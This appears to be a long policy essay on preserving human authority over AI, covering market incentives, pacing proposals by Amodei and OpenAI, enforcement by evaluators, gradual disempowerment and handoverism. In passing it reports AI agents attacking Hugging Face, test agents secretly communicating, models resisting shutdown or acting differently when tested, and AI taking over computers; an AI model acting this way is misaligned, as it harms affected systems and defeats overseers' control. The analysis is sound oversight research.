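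Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants businesses to have more control over the AI models they use, according to *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026). A bank that can set firm limits on an agent, for example, can give it work that the bank would otherwise keep for staff.

But reliability and human control only partly overlap. A company soon notices if an AI system gets invoices wrong. It is much less likely to notice that a model would resist shutdown in some rare situation, or that it behaves differently when its input looks like a test. So the market may reward the kind of safety that customers see every day and neglect the kind that matters most for final human authority. Albergotti also thinks unpredictability is part of what makes today's models powerful. If so, even making them more reliable in ways customers notice could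 make them less capable.

Anthropic's lead in sales to businesses doesn't settle whether buyers pay for trust. The company presents itself as safety-focused, but it also has one of the two highest-scoring models, and its customers may simply want the best one. A better test would compare sales of two models with similar ability and price, where only one came with strong outside evidence that people could control it.

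Buyers might learn from accidents what they don't learn from tests. Suleyman called the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 "a warning shot". Such an attack takes up engineers' time, and this one interrupted OpenAI's training, but the company still took in $10 billion that quarter. It might have earned more without the attack, but its sales didn't fall enough to frighten other developers into caution.

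A careful company can also suffer from a careless rival's accident if customers or governments lose trust in AI as a whole. Suleyman responded to the attack by saying it was time for the labs to coordinate to keep control of the technology, not by offering Microsoft as the safer alternative.

### Whether a developer can afford to wait

A developer that is far enough ahead can delay somewhat and keep its lead, as the leader could in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. But at the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level, so neither had a lead over the other that would allow a delay. They were about three months ahead of the best open-weight model, and a month of extra testing would use up a third of that lead.

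Microsoft can fund slow, careful work from its software and cloud businesses, even without a lead over other developers. It also doesn't need its own models to sell AI products, because it offers OpenAI's models to cloud customers and uses them in its Copilot assistant. Its stake in OpenAI may be worth more than $100 billion. Microsoft can still do well if humanist superintelligence arrives late.

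But this makes Microsoft a poor test of whether careful AI can compete. Its code applies only to models it builds itself, so if customers prefer an OpenAI model and buy it through Microsoft, Microsoft still earns money but its limits don't apply to that model. Developers without such a fallback have less time. Anthropic has to pay for the computing power it has ordered and now answers to public shareholders, who may not accept a long delay for safety work they cannot see. Even Microsoft's investors could ask why it should train expensive models if it can sell OpenAI's.

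Suleyman saw part of this problem from the start. He conceded that less safe versions of superintelligence might "develop faster and operate more freely", and called this a collective action problem that needs coordination among companies and governments. He thinks a company can begin alone by being open about its aims, but he doesn't claim that it can keep humans in charge by itself.

### The race to the top

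In its first years, Anthropic spoke of starting a "race to the top", an argument for why one developer beginning alone might be enough. A developer at the frontier would adopt a good safety practice and publish it. Customers, employees and regulators would then ask its rivals why they didn't do the same, and the rivals would copy it to avoid looking worse. The first developer would lose its advantage and have to find another improvement, so safety would rise across the industry.

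The argument requires the careful company to stay near the front, since few rivals would copy one that was failing. Anthropic describes its presence there as "a calculated bet". It believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others. It also treats commercial success as central to its mission. These beliefs give the company a good reason to compete hard, but it could use the same reason to excuse almost any compromise that keeps it in front.

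Some practices have spread, most notably the safety frameworks that other companies adopted after Anthropic's. This shows that one developer can influence others, but a company sacrifices much less by writing a framework than by delaying a profitable model, and Anthropic itself later rewrote its promise to pause. Companies are most likely to copy a practice when it requires little sacrifice or when customers demand it. A race to the top could therefore spread tests and published policies widely without slowing development much.

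Developers also have to agree on which practices are worth copying. Microsoft's draft states that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights, while Anthropic calls itself "deeply uncertain" whether Claude could have moral status. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* that Suleyman thinks Anthropic's way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control. Both companies want models to accept human correction, so each could still follow the other's example on that goal, but each may see the other's methods as something to avoid.

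### What would count as success

A developer would really succeed if it kept a costly limit that its rivals dropped and still held on to its customers. Microsoft could provide the first good test in 2027 if it trains strong models under the finished code and lets outsiders check that they follow it. It would also have to refuse to sell something that a competitor was selling profitably. Without such a conflict, its success would prove only that the rules cost it little. That would be welcome, but it would not show what Microsoft would do once the rules became expensive.

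Microsoft could keep the code and still fail in less obvious ways. It might quietly give its most demanding work to OpenAI's models, or general systems might overtake specialized ones in their own fields. The second would be easy to check in medicine by running a rival's latest model on the same cases as MAI-DxO. It would also be a bad sign if Microsoft fell more than about three months behind, because customers could then get the same ability from an open-weight model without Microsoft's limits.

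Time for such a test may be short. Suleyman expects models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest, according to *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If he is right, Microsoft would have perhaps a year or two of experience with its code before then. Even if Microsoft succeeded commercially, people would stay in charge only of its own systems, unless rivals copied its limits or customers left the rivals that didn't.

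## The case for limits that all developers share

Many people at the leading AI companies doubt that any developer acting alone can keep humans in charge. They think human final authority will last only if every serious competitor accepts the same limits.

Between July and November 2026, employees of these companies and then the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published versions of the argument. All of them worried about competition, but the employees wanted the ability to slow down later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted to slow down now, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a ceiling on how far AI may exceed people.

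### The ability to slow down later

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They feared that once AI systems did most AI research, capabilities might improve faster than people could understand or control them. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow this development on its own, and that the world has no tools for a coordinated slowdown.

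The signers wanted the tools in case a slowdown "ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This allowed people who disagree about whether that time has come to sign. Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks the companies must coordinate to slow down if humanity is to survive. His colleague Dean Ball doesn't know whether or when a slowdown will be needed, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

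The letter gained signatures for several days. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 a day after publication. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* put the total above 1,290, and the blogger Simon Willison reported 1,324 by August 2. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind head of AI safety Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios.

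Support varied widely between companies. Mowshowitz cites a rough count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of employees each company has on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Those percentages probably understate support among the people who build the models, because senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. SpaceXAI was notably absent. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. A shared limit has to bind the companies that like it least, so their lack of support matters more than another hundred signatures from Anthropic would.

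Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, complained more bluntly about the signers: "It is their company. They could just stop." One answer, found in the letter, is that a company that stops alone may only lose its place to a rival. That is a good reason not to stop altogether, but a weaker excuse for skipping smaller delays that a company could bear alone.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the letter was far too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as badly as AI experts disagree about AI, somebody would close the bridge at once. He also complained that phrases like "address emerging risks" could refer to models that break out of tests today or to machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous on purpose, and defends it as the way to get so many people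 to sign. But because of that ambiguity, the signatures aren't evidence of how much danger any signer would want to see before slowing down, and the companies would have to agree on that before they could act together.

### A slower pace now

On September 12, Amodei, who had signed the letter, asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had convinced him that a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's computers.

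In his view, the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers could learn little from them about how dangerous AI would behave. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He believes they could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels of capability.

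Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Each company would first give evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, limited to what could be verified. Amodei committed Anthropic to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, but he did not commit it to slow down on the same terms. The evaluators had started work by November.

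On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would, among other things, limit how quickly companies could use new models to build better ones. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successors, according to Parekh. Anthropic will voluntarily start with a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that this wait could grow over time.

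These figures roughly show how much competition matters to a company that wants to be careful. Amodei thinks a wait of 60 to 90 days would be reasonable if the law required it of everyone, but Anthropic will begin with about a fifth of that. Anthropic calls its wait an experiment, so it may later accept a longer one even if its rivals do not. It has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. A developer can evidently slow down somewhat without waiting for its rivals, though much less than its chief executive thinks the situation requires.

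The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks even the shared version is inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would come to 84 days. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because the wait covers only the newest model and researchers could keep using the previous one.

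Häggström wants AI development to stop. Amodei considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

China is also a problem for the slower pace. "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" the economist Christian Catalini asked when the employees published their letter. If American developers are three months ahead, as public models suggest, and agree to progress at half their usual speed, Chinese developers continuing at full speed would catch up in six months. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, so his plan needs either a much gentler slowdown or some way to slow Chinese developers too. He wants talks with China and continued restrictions on chip exports, which could slow Chinese companies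 without their consent.

### A ceiling that can rise

OpenAI's leaders had been moving toward shared rules for months. In June, Altman and Pachocki called for an international organization that could slow frontier development when needed, though they didn't propose using that power yet. On September 6, Pachocki (2026) again called for international coordination, along with stronger safeguards, in *An Alien Mind*. The same month, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

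Then, on November 30, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day as Amodei's second essay. They proposed two principles for standards that all frontier developers would share:

- There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people".
- A developer should have to demonstrate that it has sufficient safeguards before going past each capability threshold.

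A limit on capability could keep some models from arriving at all, whereas a 90-day wait for every new model would only delay them, however far they exceed human abilities. Altman and Brockman want a capability limit because they think even perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI whose goals are exactly those its makers intended, might be beyond people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Someone who cannot follow the reasons for a system's advice has little basis for overruling it.

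The ceiling can rise as people become more confident in safety methods, or as human abilities grow. That makes it more acceptable to companies that want to keep building, but it also creates a weakness, because the developers that would profit most from a higher ceiling are also likely to produce most of the evidence for raising it. They could only obey or disobey a fixed limit, but they can argue every few months that conditions have changed enough to move this one.

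The rule about safeguards puts the burden of proof on the developer. The developer must wait until it can show that its safeguards are adequate, even if nobody has shown that its model is dangerous. OpenAI's safety framework already has a similar rule for its most dangerous level of capability. With common thresholds, however, no company could gain time by setting easier ones for itself.

Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of progress. But they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible place to start, because most other safeguards depend on monitoring. People won't correct a fault they haven't noticed, or shut down a system that seems to be working well. A developer that can no longer follow what its model is doing also can't show that its other safeguards work.

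A threshold based on monitoring would also reward good oversight. If two companies had equally capable models, the one that could monitor its model's behavior would be allowed to continue while the other had to wait. But a monitor may catch most attempts to break the rules and miss a few, so somebody has to decide how many misses are too many.

Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. Taken literally, this is a unilateral commitment. OpenAI also argues that developers need shared rules so that careful ones don't fall behind. The two positions are compatible, because a rival could build an uncontrollable system even if OpenAI kept its promise. But it's unclear from them what OpenAI would do if it had to stop to keep its promise and its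 rivals kept going.

### Who would set the limits, and who would enforce them

The proposals differ most in how much of the machinery they contain.

| Proposal | What it asks for | Who sets the limit | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee letter, July | The ability to slow down later | Left to an international effort with US support | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei, September and November | Slower progress now | Companies in democracies with government help, then lawmakers | Evaluators working inside each company | Evaluators report incidents; courts can also hold careless companies liable for harm |
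| OpenAI, November | A ceiling relative to people, which can rise | Developers agree on standards; society decides how far AI may exceed people | Not stated | Not stated |

Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks the comparison fails. He points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited in by a company has no such power.

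That weakness matters less in an assurance game, where evaluators could help a lot by confirming that everyone was careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer might race even with evaluators watching. Since nobody knows which game applies to each developer, relying on evaluators alone is risky.

Amodei's November essay partly meets the objection, because he now wants a law to require embedded evaluators. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also wants companies that comply with the law to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Liability alone would be a poor way to enforce a speed limit, though. A company could break the limit for months without harming anyone, and after a large enough catastrophe no court could make it pay for the damage.

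Evaluators also need independence from the companies they evaluate. A framework that Anthropic proposed earlier in 2026 would bar evaluators from having financial ties to the developer. The Decoder reported that Anthropic also suggested a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Such an evaluator would be a much stronger check than one chosen by the company, and could work for OpenAI's thresholds as well as for Anthropic's speed limit.

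So far the companies have found it easiest to make shared promises that let each set its own pace. On September 29, six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei noted that the accord encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Those steps would be useful for checking compliance with a future limit, but the companies would still have to agree on one.

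### Whether principles should come before numbers

Neither the employees nor OpenAI's leaders named a number, an enforcer or a date, so a company could endorse both texts without changing its plans. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, concluded that OpenAI had found a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". Amodei also gave few details in his first essay, though in his second he said how long a wait he wants.

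The defense of leaving out a numerical limit is that companies have to agree on the principle first. OpenAI presents its standards as a starting point. Mowshowitz argues that if nobody lays the groundwork early, it will be too late to coordinate once the danger is obvious, or governments will have to do it with much worse tools. Demanding a number at the beginning would also have driven away signers who want to prepare but don't yet want to slow down. And if developers chose a limit based on a bad measure now, they could learn to stay under it while their models became more dangerous in other ways.

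According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed an earlier call by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, to prohibit the development of superintelligence until certain conditions were met. Such a ban sets a definite line and avoids negotiation over how many days to wait or how far the ceiling may rise. However, its supporters would still have to define which systems count as superintelligence, and the leading developers want to keep building toward it.

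The defense was strong in July but weaker by the end of the year. According to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all agreed with Amodei within hours of his September essay. The heads of four leading developers had therefore accepted in mid-September that the industry should slow down, and another statement of principle adds little. It would help more if each developer said, as Amodei has, how long it would wait alone and how much longer it would wait if the others did too. Rivals could compare those figures, and a company's refusal to give any would also be informative.

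### Competition as a protection

OpenAI's leaders want shared limits, but they also want competition to continue. Altman and Brockman wrote that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI had argued in its June plan that the future is safer if many people, companies and countries hold power. In an August interview, Altman worried that a handful of companies could end up controlling AI while nobody else had any say, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported.

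If only one company had very powerful AI, customers and even governments might have to accept its terms. With several comparable suppliers, they could threaten to switch. A rule that eliminated all but one developer might therefore reduce the dangers of competition but still leave most people with less authority over AI.

Competition protects people from a dominant company, but that is different from protecting them from AI that no company can control. The race models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that additional rivals can make uncontrollable AI a greater danger. Shared limits are meant to preserve competition while removing companies' reason to cut safeguards.

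Critics suspect that the limits would mostly protect the companies proposing them. Trent thinks talk of slowing the frontier works as a barrier to newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, stresses that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. If all developers slow down equally, the leader stays in front. That is a less likely reason for Altman and Musk to agree, since both were trying to catch up. But all the large companies might benefit if new competitors found it harder to enter. Anthropic's answer is to apply the obligations only to models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, which would spare most small companies.

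A cap on AI capability would be fairer to companies that are behind than an equal limit on the speed of progress, which would preserve the gaps between companies. Under a cap, those behind could keep improving while the leader waited at the threshold, and once several had reached it, they would compete on price and reliability.

Either kind of limit gives somebody the power to hold back every developer at once. Mowshowitz reports that opponents of the July letter called even preparing for such a step "international tyranny." That is an overreaction to a request for tools, but an organization able to slow every frontier developer would have more power over AI than any one company has now. Altman and Pachocki called for such an organization in June without saying who would appoint its leaders or who could overrule them.

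## The case that human authority will not last

Speed limits and ceilings would apply to the companies that train the most capable AI. But the businesses, ministries and armies that use their models would still have reason to let AI make more decisions, because people are slow and expensive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this pressure could permanently end people's influence over their own civilization, even if no AI seizes power and nobody intends it.

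Their argument starts from the reason economies and governments serve people at all. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because nothing in a modern society works without human labor and thought. This second kind of influence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Even murderous regimes needed people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. If AI did the work, a company or government could neglect people and keep running. Deliberate influence would shrink too, since a strike achieves little when nobody needs the strikers' labor.

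### How an economy could stop needing workers

In the United States, about 60% of gross domestic product has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People earn money by being useful, and companies make what those people will buy. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, so workers could move to more complex ones. AI may be able to do the complex work too, and most of the money would then no longer go to workers.

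Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures that could erode human authority over AI. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments can act faster than a rival whose managers check each choice. It can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Employing people also brings taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, they stop training for it, and the resulting shortage of experts gives employers another reason to use AI.

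Human authority can decline across an industry even if every firm where people check all important decisions continues to do so. Suppose these firms produce half of the industry's output and grow by 10% a year, while firms that let AI decide produce the other half and grow by 15%. The firms with human checks would produce 39% of the output after 10 years and 29% after 20, even though each of them had grown. If the other firms grew by 30% a year, that share would fall to 16% after 10 years.

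These figures are based on the assumption that checking slows a firm down. Where mistakes are expensive, checking can pay for itself, and customers may insist on it. The argument is therefore strongest for work where AI makes fewer costly mistakes than the people checking it.

People might stay rich even as they lost final authority over AI. They could own shares in AI companies or live on redistributed profits while a growing part of the economy served AI systems, for example by supplying more computing power. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and point out that fast economic growth could hide it. In their worse version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities. Humans would have lost final authority in both cases, but in the first, most people might not mind until they wanted something changed.

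### How a state could stop needing its citizens

Governments that depend on taxes from their citizens' work have a reason to keep those citizens productive and reasonably content. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to give its citizens representation. AI could also give the state unprecedented influence over culture and behavior, which would make it harder for citizens to organize. Today, soldiers and tax officials can also check a government by refusing orders, but that check would weaken if AI did their jobs.

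Voters could use the state to protect human work before any of this happened. But companies that profit from replacing workers would have more and more money to spend on changing policy and public opinion, and success would make them richer still. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that people could use one institution to rescue another. They also think making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough, because an obedient system can still help its owner do without other people. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

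Political power has sources other than economic usefulness. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments find pensions hard to cut. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic. Neither example is fully reassuring, because retired people live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and Norway had strong institutions before it found oil and still needs its workers. Still, the examples suggest that political rights can outlast the economic conditions that helped produce them, at least if people secure those rights early.

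A state may also be unable to run without people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that artificial general intelligence offers no prospect of a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, governments will still depend on officials who can object, and the political half of the argument is much weaker.

### Whether people would push back

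Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment for showing a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. All the feedback loops in these scenarios make matters worse, whereas real societies also react in ways that slow or reverse a trend. He borrows a comparison from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

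He also thinks expectations matter. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of AI could likewise set off political conflict long before AI could run anything. He calls such a break a "social singularity" and expects it to make the future much less predictable than a steady decline would.

Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who did consider whether people would notice and resist. They expect the resistance to fail because companies and governments would use AI to weaken it. The open door comparison also fits one decision-maker better than many competitors. If one company goes through the door and halves its costs, the others may have to follow or go out of business.

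Some opposition already exists. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data center in their community. Local protest may only move a data center to another town, but politicians have noticed the opposition. Maryland's governor Wes Moore, a possible presidential candidate, said God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity and "not to robots, not to agents".

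Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubts that AI will displace people as quickly as many expect. In an October lecture, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people who foresaw today's AI 5 or 10 years ago would have predicted far more joblessness than it has caused. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has similar doubts about the technology. EconoTimes reported that he pointed to weaknesses in robotics and self-driving and said AI still fails at many routine tasks that children can handle.

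Employment figures are better evidence of how fast the change is happening than of who makes decisions, because a loan officer who approves whatever the software recommends still counts as employed. Ball also conceded that he could be wrong. He said many basic principles of liberalism might have to go "out the window" if companies run by AI began to beat those run by people.

People also disagree about what they would lose if they no longer understood how the world worked. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. The columnist Ezra Klein worried in October about people handing over their lives one rational decision at a time. Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, replies that this seems a loss mainly to those at the top of the intellectual hierarchy, since most people already depend on others who understand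 more than they do. They do in medicine and banking, but patients can sue a doctor and voters can remove a minister, and other people understand enough to tell them when they should. Harari fears that no such people would be left.

### The view that people will hand over control, or should

Ball gave the belief that displacement is inevitable its current name, "the silent consensus". He says much of the AI industry expects machines to run companies and governments eventually, and he calls this a consensus because people "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good. He does not share it, and told a lecture audience, "I despise the silent consensus." The lecture became an essay on OpenAI's website, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which gives his own views and not necessarily the company's.

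*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with a worker at a large AI lab who could see no alternative to rule by a benevolent AI once superintelligence existed, and who thought nobody could stop superintelligence from arriving. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he considered this one much better than what he feared most, that everyone might die.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who explains the pressure in nearly the same way as Kulveit and colleagues. Roon thinks siding with the machines has been the best predictor of an organization's success in recent decades, so organizations end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever their original goals.

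Other people think handing control to AI would be right, a view that critics call handoverism. In their best-known argument, supporters say that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less or not at all. According to Mills, they apply the same reasoning to AI in general and think that once it can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical.

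The comparison is persuasive for driving, because almost everyone agrees on what a crash is, researchers can count crashes, and the passenger still chooses the destination. Researchers have no similar measure for how to divide a country's wealth or when to go to war, because people disagree about what a good result would be. Greater skill can help choose the means, but it can't settle whose aims should count.

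The blogger Scott Alexander goes further. In a passage Teslo quotes, he says that if people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo asks how people could ever be sure the AI was benevolent, and at what point most of humanity would get to consent. The proposal is also in tension with its own premise that the AI is aligned. If most people want to keep control, an AI that respected their wishes would let them. It would rule only if it put what it thought was good for them above what they wanted, and many people would not call that alignment.

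### What AI leaders have said

Mills reported on November 25 that some employees at Anthropic had reached a consensus that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Dario Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that gains in efficiency or security could never justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination.

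In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei thinks letting AI govern would be "a terrible idea" but has a "mixed" view of letting it complete whole tasks, such as designing a drug or writing software. Amodei would accept limits on AI that builds its successors too autonomously. He also thinks some uses of AI may have to slow down or stop so that people can adapt to losing their jobs.

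His earlier remarks are harder to classify. In February 2026, he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI, referring to decisions on which lives or safety depend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports his denial alongside that remark and a 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders" and will order humans around. Mills explains that the prediction was about research groups where AI might take the professor's place. That authority would be limited to one field, and people could in principle withdraw it.

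Amodei's distinction fits less well with a passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he imagines an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. He offered this as one possibility and added that the systems' judgments might derive from human values. But a system that decides who gets what is governing, even if its makers call its job economic management.

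Other leaders have rejected handover. According to Mowshowitz, the Anthropic alignment researcher Jan Leike has disavowed the consensus that Ball describes. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on November 18 that people should not willingly let AI decide humanity's direction, even if it becomes far more capable than they are. He called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their control over the future. Four days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

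Altman was worried that people might choose to hand over power, while Wang feared that they might lose the ability to choose. Wang warned that if AI systems created their successors without human help, they could improve faster than people could steer them. A firm promise never to hand over power protects against the danger Altman described, but does little about Wang's.

### What others say they believe

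The evidence that people at Anthropic favor handover comes mostly from others. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also mentioned a company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is firmer evidence, but it is several years old and doesn't establish what the leadership believes now. Ball told Axios that the view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but he works for Anthropic's main rival. Mowshowitz thinks the "top AI executives" in the Axios report are mostly OpenAI's.

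In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) infers support for handover from Amodei's own writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Mowshowitz found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. No survey has established how common the view is among Anthropic's staff, and Amodei could sincerely oppose handover even if many people at his company expect it.

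Amodei fairly points out that some of his critics, themselves chief executives, repeat slogans about human control while building the same kind of systems he does. All the leading companies sell systems that do longer tasks with less supervision. If gradual disempowerment is a real danger, those products contribute to it, whatever their makers say about handing over control.

Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, thinks that drawing a line between governing and doing tasks already concedes too much. He argues that replacing people with machines is incompatible with democratic control of AI, since nobody voted for it and nobody would. This overlooks people who might welcome having less work to do. But part of his objection matches Kulveit and colleagues' argument that if citizens lost their economic leverage, they would have less power to make anyone respect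 their votes.

### From a single task to a transfer nobody can undo

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for very different things. Axios wrote of surrendering "some decision-making power". Mowshowitz objected that his coding assistant already has some, which is true but has little to do with whether people could take that power back.

| What people give to AI | Example | How they could take it back |
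|---|---|---|
| A task | A car drives one passenger to work | The passenger drives or hires a driver |
| Authority in one field | AI drives nearly all vehicles and manages traffic | The government brings back human drivers or changes the system, at some cost |
| The power to take authority back | Few people can drive, roads have no signs, and the city cannot function without the system | They can't, even if the law says they may |

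Delegating a task does not by itself lead to permanent loss of control. People have stopped doing payroll by hand, but a company that dislikes its payroll software can still replace it if a substitute exists, somebody notices the errors, and the company has the legal right to switch and enough money to cover the change.

Competition can leave people with the legal right to overrule an AI while removing most of what they need to use that right. Staff forget how to do the work they hand over to AI, or never learn it, so errors go unnoticed. Switching away from an AI also becomes more expensive if rivals keep using the faster system. A regulator might still have full authority to shut down an AI that ran the power grid, but would be unlikely to use it if a shutdown meant weeks without electricity.

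Substitutes may be less useful for AI than for payroll software. Two systems with similar training may have similar faults, and they might even cooperate. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's test agents found a way to communicate when they should have had no contact, so a second AI is not automatically an independent check on the first.

Rivals can force the decision to give up human authority most directly in war. Amodei has said that democracies may one day need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves, if their adversaries use them first. A democracy could adopt them for this reason and intend to limit them later. But if removing them meant losing to an adversary that had kept its own, the democracy could not safely restore human authority until both sides agreed to do so.

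Developing AI is probably the most dangerous task to delegate completely, because the systems that do it influence how their successors behave and whether people can correct them. Amodei does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but The Straits Times notes that he did not say where the limit should be. People could give up this task in small steps, each of them sensible, as long as the AI kept producing good code.

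A company or government can keep the ability to take back work it has delegated to AI by having staff do the work by hand from time to time, testing whether the organization can run with the AI switched off, and paying for a second supplier. Amodei has suggested something similar, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网: people may want to keep doing some things that AI does better, so that they still understand and control important matters. But a company that does this pays for both the AI and the people who could replace it, and a rival that pays only for the AI can charge less. Few companies will keep paying for both unless customers or laws require it.

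### The case for not building superintelligence

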